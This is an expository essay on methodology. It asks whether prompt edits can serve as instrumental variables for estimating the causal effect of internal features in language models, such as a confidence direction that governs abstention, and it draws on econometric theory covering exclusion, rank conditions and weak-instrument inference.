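# Prompts as instrumental variables for causal claims about language model internals

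## Why use prompts to test what an activation causes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. To do this, it computes millions of intermediate numbers. A survey led by Mueller (2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as any research that tries to understand, explain or modify a network's behaviour by studying its internal components. Researchers in this field often conclude that a particular internal quantity causes a behaviour, such as refusing a request or saying that the Colosseum is in Rome. They usually support these conclusions by overwriting the quantity while the model runs and observing what happens to the output.

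Economists can rarely set a supposed cause directly, so they have long used instrumental variables. An instrumental variable, or instrument, shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Economists infer the effect of the cause from what happens when the instrument changes. For a language model, the instrument would be a change to the prompt, with no edits to the network itself.

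### Activations and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes along the way.

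Single activations rarely have an obvious meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions or units in activation space that they take to represent some property, such as the language of a sentence. They often find a feature by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature purely geometrically and treats its meaning as a separate empirical question, which seems the right order.

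In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use an internal estimate of being right when they decline to answer. They gave 1,000 factual questions with four options each to OpenAI's GPT-4o and recorded the calibrated probability of the option it chose. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its confidence in the first round predicted which ones. An extra 0.1 of confidence went with an abstention rate about 12 percentage points lower. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with public weights, they also extracted a direction in the residual stream by subtracting the mean activation over 25 low-confidence trials from the mean over 25 high-confidence ones. In this example, the feature is an activation's position along such a direction, and the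 behaviour is declining to answer.

The feature could predict the behaviour without causing it. Questions that lower confidence may also be obscure, oddly worded, or on topics where training has made the model cautious. Each of these properties may affect the activations in its own way, and any of them could cause the model to abstain while confidence merely correlates with abstention. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem with refusals, where a layer's activations may predict refusal accurately because earlier layers encode some other concept that affects both those activations and refusal.

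Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the difficulty of each question, how well outside sources covered it, and ten summary measures of its wording and topic. The effect of confidence remained about ten times as large as that of any alternative. This is decent evidence, but a regression adjusts only for the confounders that researchers measure.

Confounding is possible in a language model even though every internal value can be inspected. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that a network is deterministic once the input is fixed, and that randomness enters only through the choice of inputs. Confounding also enters through the inputs, because one text determines all the features at once and they therefore vary together from prompt to prompt. Nobody knows which of the other activations to hold constant.

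The confidence direction in Gemma may mix confidence with a leaning towards abstention. To build it, Kumaran and colleagues sorted trials by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option. The two groups therefore differed in both answer confidence (0.64 against 0.29) and the probability of abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). The researchers chose this method because steering vectors are supposed to come from the setting in which they are applied. But if the direction does include a leaning towards abstention, we should expect it to predict abstention. A direction taken from the first round, where abstaining was not an option, would separate confidence from abstention better.

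Other experiments suggest that directions that predict a behaviour well often have little effect on it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicting instructions, such as demands for both JSON and plain text. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 on the behavioural measure when the experimenters added it to the activations, while an average of several probes reached 0.530. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) also reports that linear probes often capture directions with little causal effect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), steering along a refusal direction changed refusals, but steering along a direction for correct answers gave no comparable control.

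### Patching and steering

Those experiments use one of the two standard interventions. The other is activation patching, which *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the primary tool of mechanistic interpretability. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves some activations, and copies them into a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark that the model uses. To test confidence, a researcher would copy activations from a question the model answers readily into a run on a question where it abstains.

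Steering does not need a second input. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations during the run, usually at one layer, without changing the model's weights. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) traces the method to early work that built the vector from pairs of contrasting prompts. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma along their confidence direction, the abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence.

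Patching and steering can both put the model in a state outside the natural distribution, the range of activations and their frequencies that ordinary text produces in the unmodified network. Patching combines part of the computation for one text with the rest of the computation for another. Steering adds a shift that perhaps no sentence would cause. Training never shaped the network's response to such states, so the response may be a poor guide to how the network ordinarily works. In particular, the intervention may open a hidden pathway, a route from activation to output that is inactive on natural inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the absence of such pathways among the assumptions that patching studies rely on and almost never state.

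Papers disagree about how often interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions often do, while *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that its own interventions in Gemma 3 stayed within normal variability. Changing the prompt doesn't edit activations directly, so any state the model reaches is one that some text produces. The text still has to be ordinary, because a bizarre prompt may lead to activations as unusual as any that steering creates.

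### The instrumental variable

The textbook example of an instrumental variable is a drug trial in which researchers randomly assign half the patients to take a drug, but only some of that half take it. Comparing patients who took the drug with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who stick to a prescription tend to differ in other ways, such as diet or general health. Since the assignment was random, the researchers instead compare everyone assigned to the drug with everyone else, then scale up the difference in recovery to account for the assigned patients who never took it. *Nonparametric Bounds in Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) starts from this setup, with random assignment as the instrument for the treatment people received.

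Four conditions have to hold:

- Relevance: the assignment changes how many people take the drug.
- Independence: the assignment is unrelated to anything else that affects recovery. A fair coin toss secures this.
- Exclusion: the assignment affects recovery only by getting people to take the drug. If patients in the drug group also start to exercise because they expect to get better, exclusion fails.
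- Monotonicity: the assignment never works backwards. There are no contrary patients who take the drug only when the coin toss goes against it.

The American Marketing Association's *Unpacking the Instrumental Variables Approach* gives the same list but calls relevance the "inclusion restriction". It also adds the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires, among other things, that one person's assignment not affect other people's outcomes.

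Researchers can check relevance in their data, but they generally cannot check exclusion the same way, and it is the condition that accepted instruments turn out to violate. For example, economists used rainfall as an instrument in research on war and national economies until later work, cited in *IV Co-Scientist* (2026), raised doubts because rain may affect the outcome directly.

Instruments can also act on a person's beliefs. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) gave randomly chosen employers information about automation and used it as an instrument to estimate how their beliefs affected their firms' plans. A prompt would have to act on a model's internals in a similar way, and it shares a difficulty with this experiment. The information shifted beliefs about four occupations together, so the paper does not interpret any one coefficient as the effect of changing a single belief while the others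 stay fixed.

### The prompt change as the instrument

In the proposed design, the prompt change is the instrument, the feature is the supposed cause, and the output is the outcome. The researcher applies the change to a base text, here a single multiple-choice question. This base text is the context, and it corresponds to the patient in the trial.

Suppose a researcher writes two versions of each question. One adds a true sentence about the question's subject, and the control adds a sentence of equal length about something irrelevant. The relevant sentence should raise the model's confidence. The researcher measures the confidence feature and the probability of abstaining in both versions, then calculates how much that probability changed per unit change in the feature.

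Relevance is easy to verify because the researcher can read the activations directly. Independence holds by design because the researcher chooses the prompt. The researcher can also run both versions of every question, which is impossible with a patient in a drug trial. This helps with monotonicity too. A useful sentence might lower the model's confidence on a question if it contradicts a wrong answer the model was confident in, and the researcher could see this by comparing the two runs for each question. Separate runs of a model with fixed weights also do not interfere with one another.

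However, randomising the prompts does not randomise the feature. *Representation Learning for Semiparametric Causal Mediation Analysis under No Essential Heterogeneity* (2026) notes that randomising a treatment removes confounding between the treatment and the outcome, but not between an intermediate variable and the outcome. A plain regression of abstention on confidence would still mix the effect of confidence with the effects of everything that varies with it. The instrumental variable estimate uses only the change in confidence that the prompt change caused, and it is valid only if the prompt change affected the output entirely through confidence.

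The weak point is that a prompt can affect a transformer's output by many routes besides the measured activation. Even if the researcher measures confidence at the last token of the prompt in a middle layer, later layers can still attend directly to the tokens of the added sentence. A natural change of wording is also likely to change the features that confound the original correlation. For example, if text that raises confidence usually makes the topic more familiar too, the added sentence will probably do both.

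One prompt change in the confidence study would clearly fail as an instrument for confidence. In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. Abstention responded strongly, but the instruction targets the rule for using confidence rather than the confidence itself. With Gemma, the original wording produced only 34.4% abstention even above the 80% threshold, so they generated 20 paraphrases with the same meaning, and 13 of these exceeded 80% abstention at the top threshold. Wording alone can evidently change the outcome a lot. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that in prompt experiments generally, an edit meant to change one variable, such as a patient's gender, also changes the wording, so its effect has to exceed what a harmless rewording would produce.

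A successful estimate could show that moving along a direction changes abstention, but it would also leave open whether that direction should be called confidence. The essay *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* raises a similar question about attention heads that supposedly cause truthfulness.

### Whether anyone has run the full design

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full design on a language model, using a prompt change as the instrument and a measured internal feature as the supposed cause, and estimating how the change in output relates to the change in the feature. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to state their assumptions, as econometricians do, but say their proposal "does not import instrumental variables". None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions.

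Several studies use part of this design. *Causal Intervention Improves Implicit Sentiment Analysis* (2022) uses random perturbation as an instrument, but it treats the sentence as the cause and aims to improve a sentiment classifier. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) inserts errors into a model's written reasoning, calls the errors an instrumental variable, and measures how often the model prefers the original to the damaged version. It does not read activations, so it provides no estimate of how much the errors changed an internal cause.

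*OrthoFormer* (Luo, 2026) applies instrumental variables inside a transformer, using the network's own earlier hidden states as instruments. Luo built the architecture for this purpose and tested it only on synthetic data. Earlier states share some of the confounding that affects later ones, and Luo shows that the resulting bias shrinks as the gap between the states grows but never disappears. A prompt change that the experimenter picks at random does not share this confounding.

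*Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) is closer in its use of prompts. It tells a model to assume mastery of a mathematical concept and treats the instruction as an intervention on that concept, while conceding that the prompt may not set the internal state exactly. It argues that the internal mechanism does not matter because the experimenter chose the prompt independently of the problem's difficulty. That argument holds for the effect of the prompt, but a claim about the effect of a feature depends on the internal mechanism.

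The closest precedent is probably *Representation Without Control* (2026), which studies whether models gamble differently when earlier gains and losses have been realised. It varies this status in prompts, reads the status from activations, and steers along the resulting direction, with the size of the next wager as one outcome. But it analyses these three stages separately, and does not use the prompts' effect on the readout to estimate the readout's effect on the wager.

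## What a prompt instrument would estimate

An instrumental variable estimate of a feature's effect divides the prompt's effect on the output by its effect on the feature. Whether this ratio equals the feature's actual effect depends on how the prompt acts inside the network.

### The causal graph

The confidence example has four variables:

- Z, the prompt change: 1 if the prompt contains the true sentence about the question's subject, 0 if it contains the irrelevant one.
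- M, the feature: the position along the confidence direction at the last token of the prompt, in some middle layer.
- R, the rest of that layer: all other directions at the last token, and every activation at the earlier tokens.
- Y, the output: here the log-odds of answering, meaning the logarithm of the probability of answering divided by the probability of abstaining.

Z and the context (the question itself) both have arrows to M and R, and M and R have arrows to Y. Neither Z nor the context has a direct arrow to Y, because a transformer computes everything after a layer from that layer's activations. R excludes activations in later layers. Some of them change because M changes, and holding them fixed would block the effect under study.

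*Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) sets out the standard graph, in which an unobserved variable influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. In the network, the context is this common cause, and its influence on the output that bypasses M runs through R. Because the researcher can read every number in R, a regression that adjusts for R might seem enough to estimate M's effect on the output without an instrument.

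In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) study how an attribute of a text, such as humour, affects its readers. Humorous passages in film scripts also tend to be optimistic, so comparing passages with and without humour gives the combined effect of humour and whatever usually comes with it. They want the isolated effect, where the rest of the text follows the same distribution whether or not the humour is there. To estimate it, they adjust for a numerical representation of the rest of the text. The difficulty is that a more detailed representation predicts readers' reactions better but also predicts the humour better, until hardly any texts remain that differ in humour and are alike in everything else. Their bound on the squared bias contains the product of two terms, one for each side of this trade-off.

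This problem is probably extreme in a transformer layer. Other directions and other tokens are likely to carry much of the same information as M, so adjusting for all of R would leave almost no variation in M to learn from. An instrument can avoid this problem because it creates variation in M whose origin the researcher knows.

"The effect of M with R held fixed" also needs a definition. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that a counterfactual claim about a network has no clear meaning until someone states which variables stay fixed. If M is a position along a direction, the obvious choice is to fix the positions along all perpendicular directions. A researcher might instead use a sparse autoencoder and fix the amounts of the other directions it has learned. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to express each activation vector as a combination of a few learned directions out of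 many. These directions are generally not perpendicular, so two researchers could read M with the same probe and still be asking about different movements of the activation vector. The learned directions also depend on the autoencoder's size. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder had no counterpart in a smaller one trained on the same data.

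### Dividing one change by the other

Assume for simplicity that everything is linear and that one unit of M has the same effect β in every context. Then

M = a + pZ + u

Y = b + βM + v

where a and b are constants, and u and v vary from context to context. The term v contains the influence of R. Since one text sets both M and R, u and v are correlated, and a plain regression of Y on M mixes β with that correlation.

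Random assignment of Z makes u and v the same on average in both versions of the prompt. The average of M then differs between the versions by p, the first stage, and the average of Y differs by βp, the reduced form. Dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives the Wald ratio, which equals β only if v does not depend on Z. This condition is the exclusion restriction in this notation.

Imbens uses the example of how demand for whiting responded to price at New York's Fulton fish market over 111 days. In a plain regression, a 1% higher price went with about 0.54% lower sales. But the price may be high on a given day because buyers want a lot of fish, which hides part of the effect. Storms at sea reduce the catch and presumably do not change how much people want to buy at a given price. On stormy days, the logarithm of the price was 0.34 higher and the logarithm of the quantity was 0.36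 lower. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives −1.08 (from unrounded figures), which is twice the regression estimate but less precise, with a standard error of 0.46 compared with 0.18.

Two-stage least squares gives the same estimate and also works with several instruments. The researcher first regresses M on Z and replaces each value of M with its predicted value, then regresses Y on the predictions. With a single yes-or-no instrument, the predictions take only two values, the average of M under each version of the prompt. The second regression fits a line through the average of Y at each of those values, and the slope of that line is the Wald ratio.

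With several prompt changes, the first regression includes all of them. If M also has several components, β becomes a list of effects, one for each. Ailer, Hartford and Kilbertus (2023), in *Sequential Underspecified Instrument Selection for Cause-Effect Estimation*, give the general formula, which in the present letters is

β̂ = (MᵀPM)⁻¹ MᵀPY, with P = Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ

Z, M and Y are tables with one row per model run. Multiplying by P replaces each column with its prediction from the instruments, so the formula is an ordinary regression on those predictions.

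### Running the same context twice

In the fish market example, each day is either stormy or fair, so nobody can observe the same day in both conditions. Imbens's other main example has the same limitation. Researchers sent randomly chosen physicians a letter encouraging flu vaccination, which raised the vaccination rate among their patients by 11.9 percentage points and lowered flu-related hospital visits by 1.5 points. The ratio of the second change to the first is −0.125, with a standard error of 0.090. Nobody can identify the patients who got the vaccine because of the letter, since each patient's physician either received it or did not.

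With a language model, the researcher can run each question under both sentences and record the exact change in M and in Y. The average change in Y divided by the average change in M is the Wald ratio. Both runs of a question share its peculiarities. Z is also balanced exactly across the questions, whereas a coin toss would balance it only on average.

The remaining randomness comes from the choice of questions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats the target of an interpretability experiment as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and notes that changing either distribution changes the claim. For a prompt instrument, the interventions include the particular sentences used, so "the effect of confidence on geography questions, using sentences like these" is a more accurate description than "the effect of confidence".

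The same paper gives a formula for the number of cases needed to estimate an average. If Y is the probability of abstaining, the change in Y between two runs lies between −1 and 1. Adapted to that range, the formula gives about 2,950 questions to estimate the average change to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. Real data would usually need fewer, because the formula covers the worst case. It also assumes that the researcher fixes the number in advance instead of stopping when the result looks good. A researcher who tries many sentences and keeps only those that moved the output as hoped also loses the benefit of random assignment.

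Paired runs still leave one quantity out of sight. Write M₀ and R₀ for the state of the layer under the control sentence, M₁ and R₁ for its state under the relevant one, and h for the rest of the network, so that Y = h(M, R). The change in Y splits into two parts:

h(M₁, R₁) − h(M₀, R₀) = [h(M₁, R₀) − h(M₀, R₀)] + [h(M₁, R₁) − h(M₁, R₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the feature alone. The second is the effect of everything else that the sentence changed. Separating them requires h(M₁, R₀), the model's output with the new confidence and everything else unchanged. Probably no prompt produces that state. Activation patching can compute this output by overwriting M, but risks leaving the natural distribution. The prompt design avoids overwriting M but has to assume that the second bracket is zero. Imbens's strict version of the exclusion restriction requires it to be zero for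 every unit. If the feature's effect is the same in every context, the second bracket only has to be zero on average.

Paired runs therefore establish the effect of the prompt, but a claim about the feature requires a further assumption. Interpretability papers seem to make such assumptions often. In a pilot study, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could interpret about half as stronger than the reported evidence allowed.

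### What a side effect does to the ratio

Suppose exclusion fails, and the prompt change also raises Y by an amount g while M stays where it is:

Y = b + βM + gZ + v

The reduced form is now βp + g, so the Wald ratio is β + g/p. The error, g/p, is the side effect divided by the first stage.

In a linear model, g is a sum over the activations in R. Each activation contributes how much the sentence changed it, multiplied by its effect on Y. So a change in R does no harm if the activations that change have no effect on Y. The contributions could also cancel, but it would be unwise to count on that.

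Suppose M is measured in standard deviations across ordinary questions, and one unit of confidence adds 0.5 to the log-odds of answering. The relevant sentence raises confidence by 2 units. It also makes the topic more familiar, which separately adds 0.4 to the log-odds. The output rises by 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.4, so the ratio is 1.4 / 2 = 0.7 instead of the true 0.5. A different sentence with the same side effect raises confidence by only 0.4 units. The output then rises by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, three times the true effect.

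| True effect β | First stage p | Side effect g | Reduced form | Wald ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The last row is the most worrying because a feature with no effect appears to have twice the effect that confidence has in the first row. Running more questions would not fix this, because the estimate would converge on the wrong number.

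A stronger prompt change does not necessarily solve the problem either. If a longer passage doubles both the rise in confidence and the rise in familiarity, g/p stays the same. The researcher needs an edit that changes M a lot relative to everything else that affects the output, and experiments on real edits show that such edits are hard to find.

Random assignment does not ensure exclusion, the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. A physician who receives a letter encouraging flu shots might also give patients other advice that keeps them out of hospital. Similarly, a sentence added to a prompt necessarily changes the activations at its own tokens, and those changes might affect the output without passing through the internal feature being studied. Imbens calls exclusion the most critical of the instrumental variables assumptions and typically the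 most controversial.

 

One way to deal with g is to estimate it. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, look for a subgroup in which the instrument does not affect the supposed cause. If the instrument still changes the outcome there, it must be acting by another route, and the size of the change is an estimate of g. They then use this estimate in an existing method for instruments that are only approximately valid.

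The approach suits a network well because paired runs show exactly which questions have an unchanged M. If the log-odds of answering rise by 0.4 on those questions, subtracting 0.4 from the reduced form of 1.4 and dividing by 2 recovers the true effect of 0.5. However, questions on which the sentence fails to raise confidence may be unusual in other ways, and g may differ on other questions. If g could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, the sentence with the large first stage still gives a useful range for the effect, from 0.4 to 0.6, while the sentence with the small first stage gives a range from 0 to 1.

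Reporting such a range would also show how the conclusions change if an assumption fails, which Lin and Liu demand of interpretability papers.

### How much of the layer to count as the cause

The researcher can shrink R by putting more of the layer into M. If M is the whole layer at every token position, R is empty and exclusion holds exactly, because the prompt has no other route to the output. Confounding within the network also disappears, so there is little left for an instrument to correct.

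The rank condition is harder to meet when M is larger. To estimate the separate effect of each component of M, two-stage least squares needs at least as many instruments as M has dimensions, and these instruments have to push M in linearly independent directions. If M is a whole layer with 1,000 dimensions per token and the prompt has 40 tokens, M has 40,000 dimensions, and writing that many suitable prompt changes is impractical. Even with enough prompt changes, the estimated linear effects would describe the later layers only crudely, because those layers are not linear. If M is one feature, a single prompt change is enough, but almost the whole layer is then in R, so exclusion is doubtful.

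Ailer and colleagues study what a researcher can estimate when there are fewer instruments than possible causes. Their motivating case is the effect of gut bacteria on health, where there are thousands of species and only a few antibiotics to experiment with. An antibiotic shifts the levels of bacteria without fixing them at chosen values, much as a prompt shifts activations. They prove that a researcher can still recover the projection of the effects onto the directions in which the instruments shift the causes.

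The running example shows what this means. Let M now have two components, confidence with a true effect of 0.5 and familiarity with a true effect of 0.2. The relevant sentence raises each by 2, so the output rises by 1.4 as before. The data supply one equation:

2β₁ + 2β₂ = 1.4

Any two effects that add up to 0.7 satisfy it. Ailer and colleagues' estimator returns the smallest such pair, 0.35 and 0.35. This pair correctly predicts the effect of raising confidence and familiarity by equal amounts, but it gives no information about the effect of raising one and lowering the other.

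A second sentence that raises confidence by 2 and familiarity by 0.5 would raise the output by 1.1, which gives a second equation, 2β₁ + 0.5β₂ = 1.1. The only solution to both equations is β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.2. A second sentence that raises both features by 3 would add no information, because its equation is the first one multiplied by 1.5. The number of instruments matters less than whether they move the features in different proportions.

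The two sentences do not have to appear in the same experiment. Ailer and colleagues show how to combine estimates from separate experiments to get the result that randomising all the instruments at once would have given. They wanted this because giving a mouse too many drugs at once can kill it. Prompts have a similar limit, because a prompt with dozens of simultaneous edits would no longer be ordinary text.

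Other methods replace missing instruments with assumptions. *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects* (2026) gives conditions under which the true effects are the sparsest solution to the equations, the one with the fewest nonzero effects. This could help if only a few of many candidate features affect the output. It would fail in the example above, where the sparsest solutions assign the whole 0.7 to either confidence or familiarity.

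*Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants* (2025) proves that one valid instrument can identify the effects of several causes in a linear model with independent, non-Gaussian noise. The proof uses higher-order cumulants, which describe a distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. Activations may well be non-Gaussian, but transformers are not linear, and independent noise seems unlikely because a single text sets every activation.

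Defining M as the direction in which the prompt change moves the activations on average removes one part of the exclusion problem but makes M harder to interpret. The average movement in the perpendicular directions at that token is then zero by construction, but M becomes a blend of everything the prompt change affects, including confidence and familiarity. The estimate may be right about the blend and still be uninformative about confidence. Adding familiarity to M as a separate component keeps the meaning of each part, but requires one more instrument.

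### Features that always move together

Sometimes no additional prompt will help. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, so no analysis of those texts can separate the two. They compare this to a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. For a prompt instrument, the equivalent of the magnet would be an edit that changes confidence but not familiarity, or the reverse. If ordinary language contains no such edit, prompts cannot be used to separate the two effects.

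*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) states this as precise conditions. Its autoencoders are trained on the differences between the activations of paired texts, whereas ordinary sparse autoencoders are trained on the activations themselves. One pair changes a "pretty pink round matte frame" into an "ugly grey round metallic frame", which alters three properties but keeps the shape and the object. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's removes what the two texts share.

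The method assumes that the model encodes concepts linearly, so that the difference in activations is a matrix times the difference in concepts. An encoder maps each activation difference to a short list of concept changes, and a decoder maps that list back to an activation difference. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting how many concepts may change in a typical pair.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that their method recovers the varying concepts up to an invertible linear mixture if the concept changes across all pairs span the space of those concepts and each concept has its own independent direction in the activations. This spanning condition closely resembles the rank condition. They also prove that, with sparsity and more varied pairs, the learned directions match the true ones apart from their order and scale. This requires that, for any two varying concepts,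 some pairs change one but not the other. The concepts need no labels, and a pair may change all but one of them.

On Gemma-2-2B, each method's score was the correlation between its learned dimensions and the true concepts, with 1 as a perfect match. On a dataset with two correlated concepts, only one of which changed in each pair, sparse shift autoencoders scored 0.90. A probe trained with labels scored 0.77, and GemmaScope, a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders, scored 0.58. On a refusal dataset, sparse shift autoencoders scored 0.62, barely above GemmaScope's 0.61 and well below the labelled probe's 0.90. So the method helps most when concepts are correlated but each pair changes only one of them, as the theory predicts. It is not yet a reliable way to find features such as refusal.

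The same kind of prompt pairs could therefore help choose M as well as change its value. It would be wise to find the direction with one set of pairs and estimate its effect with another, so that chance features of the first set do not bias the estimate. Finding the direction does not show whether later layers use it. Most of these experiments used the final layer, where the case for linear encoding is strongest, but claims about how a model reaches a decision often concern earlier layers.

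### Making more instruments out of the contexts

Good prompt changes are scarce, so a researcher may be tempted to construct instruments from properties of the questions. Economists do something similar. *Constructing an Instrument as a Function of Covariates* (Stewart, 2025) describes a study of how house prices affect consumer spending. Its instrument was interest rates multiplied by a measure of housing supply, both of which were also in the model as covariates, meaning background variables that the analysis adjusts for. The equivalent here would be to multiply a question's length by the rarity of its subject and use the product as an instrument for confidence.

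Stewart proves that the estimate from such an instrument can be wrong by any amount, even when the true effect is linear and the same for everyone. The analysis adjusts for length and rarity linearly. If their joint effect on abstention is nonlinear, the instrument picks up the nonlinear part, which is then counted as an effect of confidence. In simulations based on published economic models, the 95% confidence interval missed the true value in three of four cases.

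Andrews, Barahona and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Structural IV Estimands*, reach a related conclusion for more complicated models. They require, at minimum, that the estimate be zero when the supposed cause has no effect. If the researcher's model is wrong in other respects, meeting this requirement generally takes as many "strongly excluded" instruments as there are parameters describing the effect. A strongly excluded instrument must draw on a variable that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause, and the instrument's average must not depend on the covariates. Without enough of these instruments, the estimate can be far from zero when there is no effect, even if every covariate is randomly assigned. In their simulations of beer demand, the resulting bias was sometimes larger than the bias from ignoring confounding.

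In *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations*, Dean, Fields and colleagues (2026) present ZNet, a neural network that automates the search for instruments by splitting observed variables into a confounding part and a part that behaves like an instrument. They urge caution about instruments found this way, and a researcher who can edit the prompt has less need of them.

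Context properties have one legitimate use, in combination with the randomised edit. Suppose the relevant sentence raises confidence and familiarity by 2 each on obscure questions, but raises confidence by 2 and familiarity by only 0.5 on well-known ones. The two groups of questions then give the same two equations as the two different sentences did before, and the solution is again 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying the edit by a question's obscurity passes the test of Andrews and colleagues, provided the researcher first centres Z so that its average is zero.

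This requires the effects to be the same in both groups. If familiarity had no effect on well-known questions, the output for those questions would rise by 1.0 instead of 1.1, and the same algebra would give an estimate of 0.43 for the effect of confidence.

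## Weak instruments and local average effects

In most of the examples so far, the researcher knows the first stage exactly, and confidence has the same effect on every question. In a real experiment, the researcher has to estimate the first stage from a sample of questions, and confidence probably matters more for some questions than for others. Economists have long dealt with both problems. Sampling noise is a much smaller problem for prompts than for economic data. Variation in the effect between contexts is about as serious as it is in economic data, but easier to examine.

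### Why a small first stage causes trouble

Andrews, Stock and Sun (2019), in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression*, call instruments weak when they are almost uncorrelated with the supposed cause. Researchers usually measure strength with the first-stage F statistic, which tests whether the instruments shift the cause at all. With one instrument, they calculate F by dividing the estimated first-stage effect by its standard error and squaring the result. If a sentence raises confidence by 0.4 on average, with a standard error of 0.2, F is 4.

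The problem arises because the reduced form is divided by an estimate of the first stage. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 and the true first stage is 0.4, so the reduced form is 0.2. The estimated first stage could easily come out as 0.1 or 0.7, and the ratio would then be 2 or 0.29. The conventional 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, assumes that estimates follow a bell curve, and these ratios don't. Andrews, Stock and Sun ran simulations based on analyses in the *American Economic Review*. When F was low, tests designed to reject the true effect 5% of the time sometimes rejected it more than 30% of the time.

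Machine learning researchers often get their intervals from the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on resampled data. This does not generally help when instruments are weak. The worst case is a true first stage of zero, but the estimated first stage is never exactly zero, so resampling leaves this case out.

### The threshold of 10

Staiger and Stock (1997), in *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, proposed the rule of thumb that a first-stage F below 10 is a warning sign of weak instruments. Of 18 articles in the *American Economic Review* between 1988 and 1992 that used two-stage least squares, none reported this statistic.

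In 2005 Stock and Motohiro Yogo replaced the rule of thumb with formal tests based on two definitions of weakness. Under the first, instruments are weak if the bias of two-stage least squares could exceed 10% of the bias of a plain regression. Ruling this out requires an F between 9 and 11.52 with 3 to 30 instruments, which supports the threshold of 10. Under the second, instruments are weak if a nominal 5% test could reject a true hypothesis more than 15% of the time. Ruling this out requires an F of 8.96 with one instrument but 44.78 with 30.

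Even under the second definition, a test can be wrong three times as often as it should be. Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2021), in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, calculated that with one instrument, the conventional interval is fully reliable only if F is at least 104.7. For smaller values, they give a factor to multiply the standard error by: about 1.10 when F is 50, 1.75 when F is 10 and 9.5 when F is 4. When they applied these factors to published results that had an F above 10 and looked statistically significant, about a quarter were no longer significant.

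The figure of 104.7 protects against the worst case, where the confounding is extreme. When the correlation between the error terms u and v is 0.5, the conventional test rejects a true hypothesis less than 5% of the time. But a researcher who needs an instrument because of confounding has little basis for assuming that the confounding is mild.

With a single prompt change, Andrews, Stock and Sun recommend reporting an Anderson-Rubin interval whatever the value of F, so the researcher doesn't need a threshold. To construct the interval from paired runs, the researcher picks a candidate effect, such as 0.5, and for every question subtracts 0.5 times the change in confidence from the change in the log-odds of answering. If 0.5 is correct and exclusion holds on average, the remainders should average zero, apart from sampling noise. The interval contains every candidate that passes this test.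 The method never divides by the first stage, so it works however weak the instrument is.

An Anderson-Rubin interval is infinitely long when the data cannot rule out a first stage of zero, which at the 95% level means an F below 3.84. This is correct, because an instrument that may not move the cause puts no limit on how large the cause's effect could be. Among 34 published analyses with one instrument, Andrews, Stock and Sun found infinite intervals in two. The other intervals were on average 56.5% longer than the conventional ones, but the difference almost disappeared where F was above 50.

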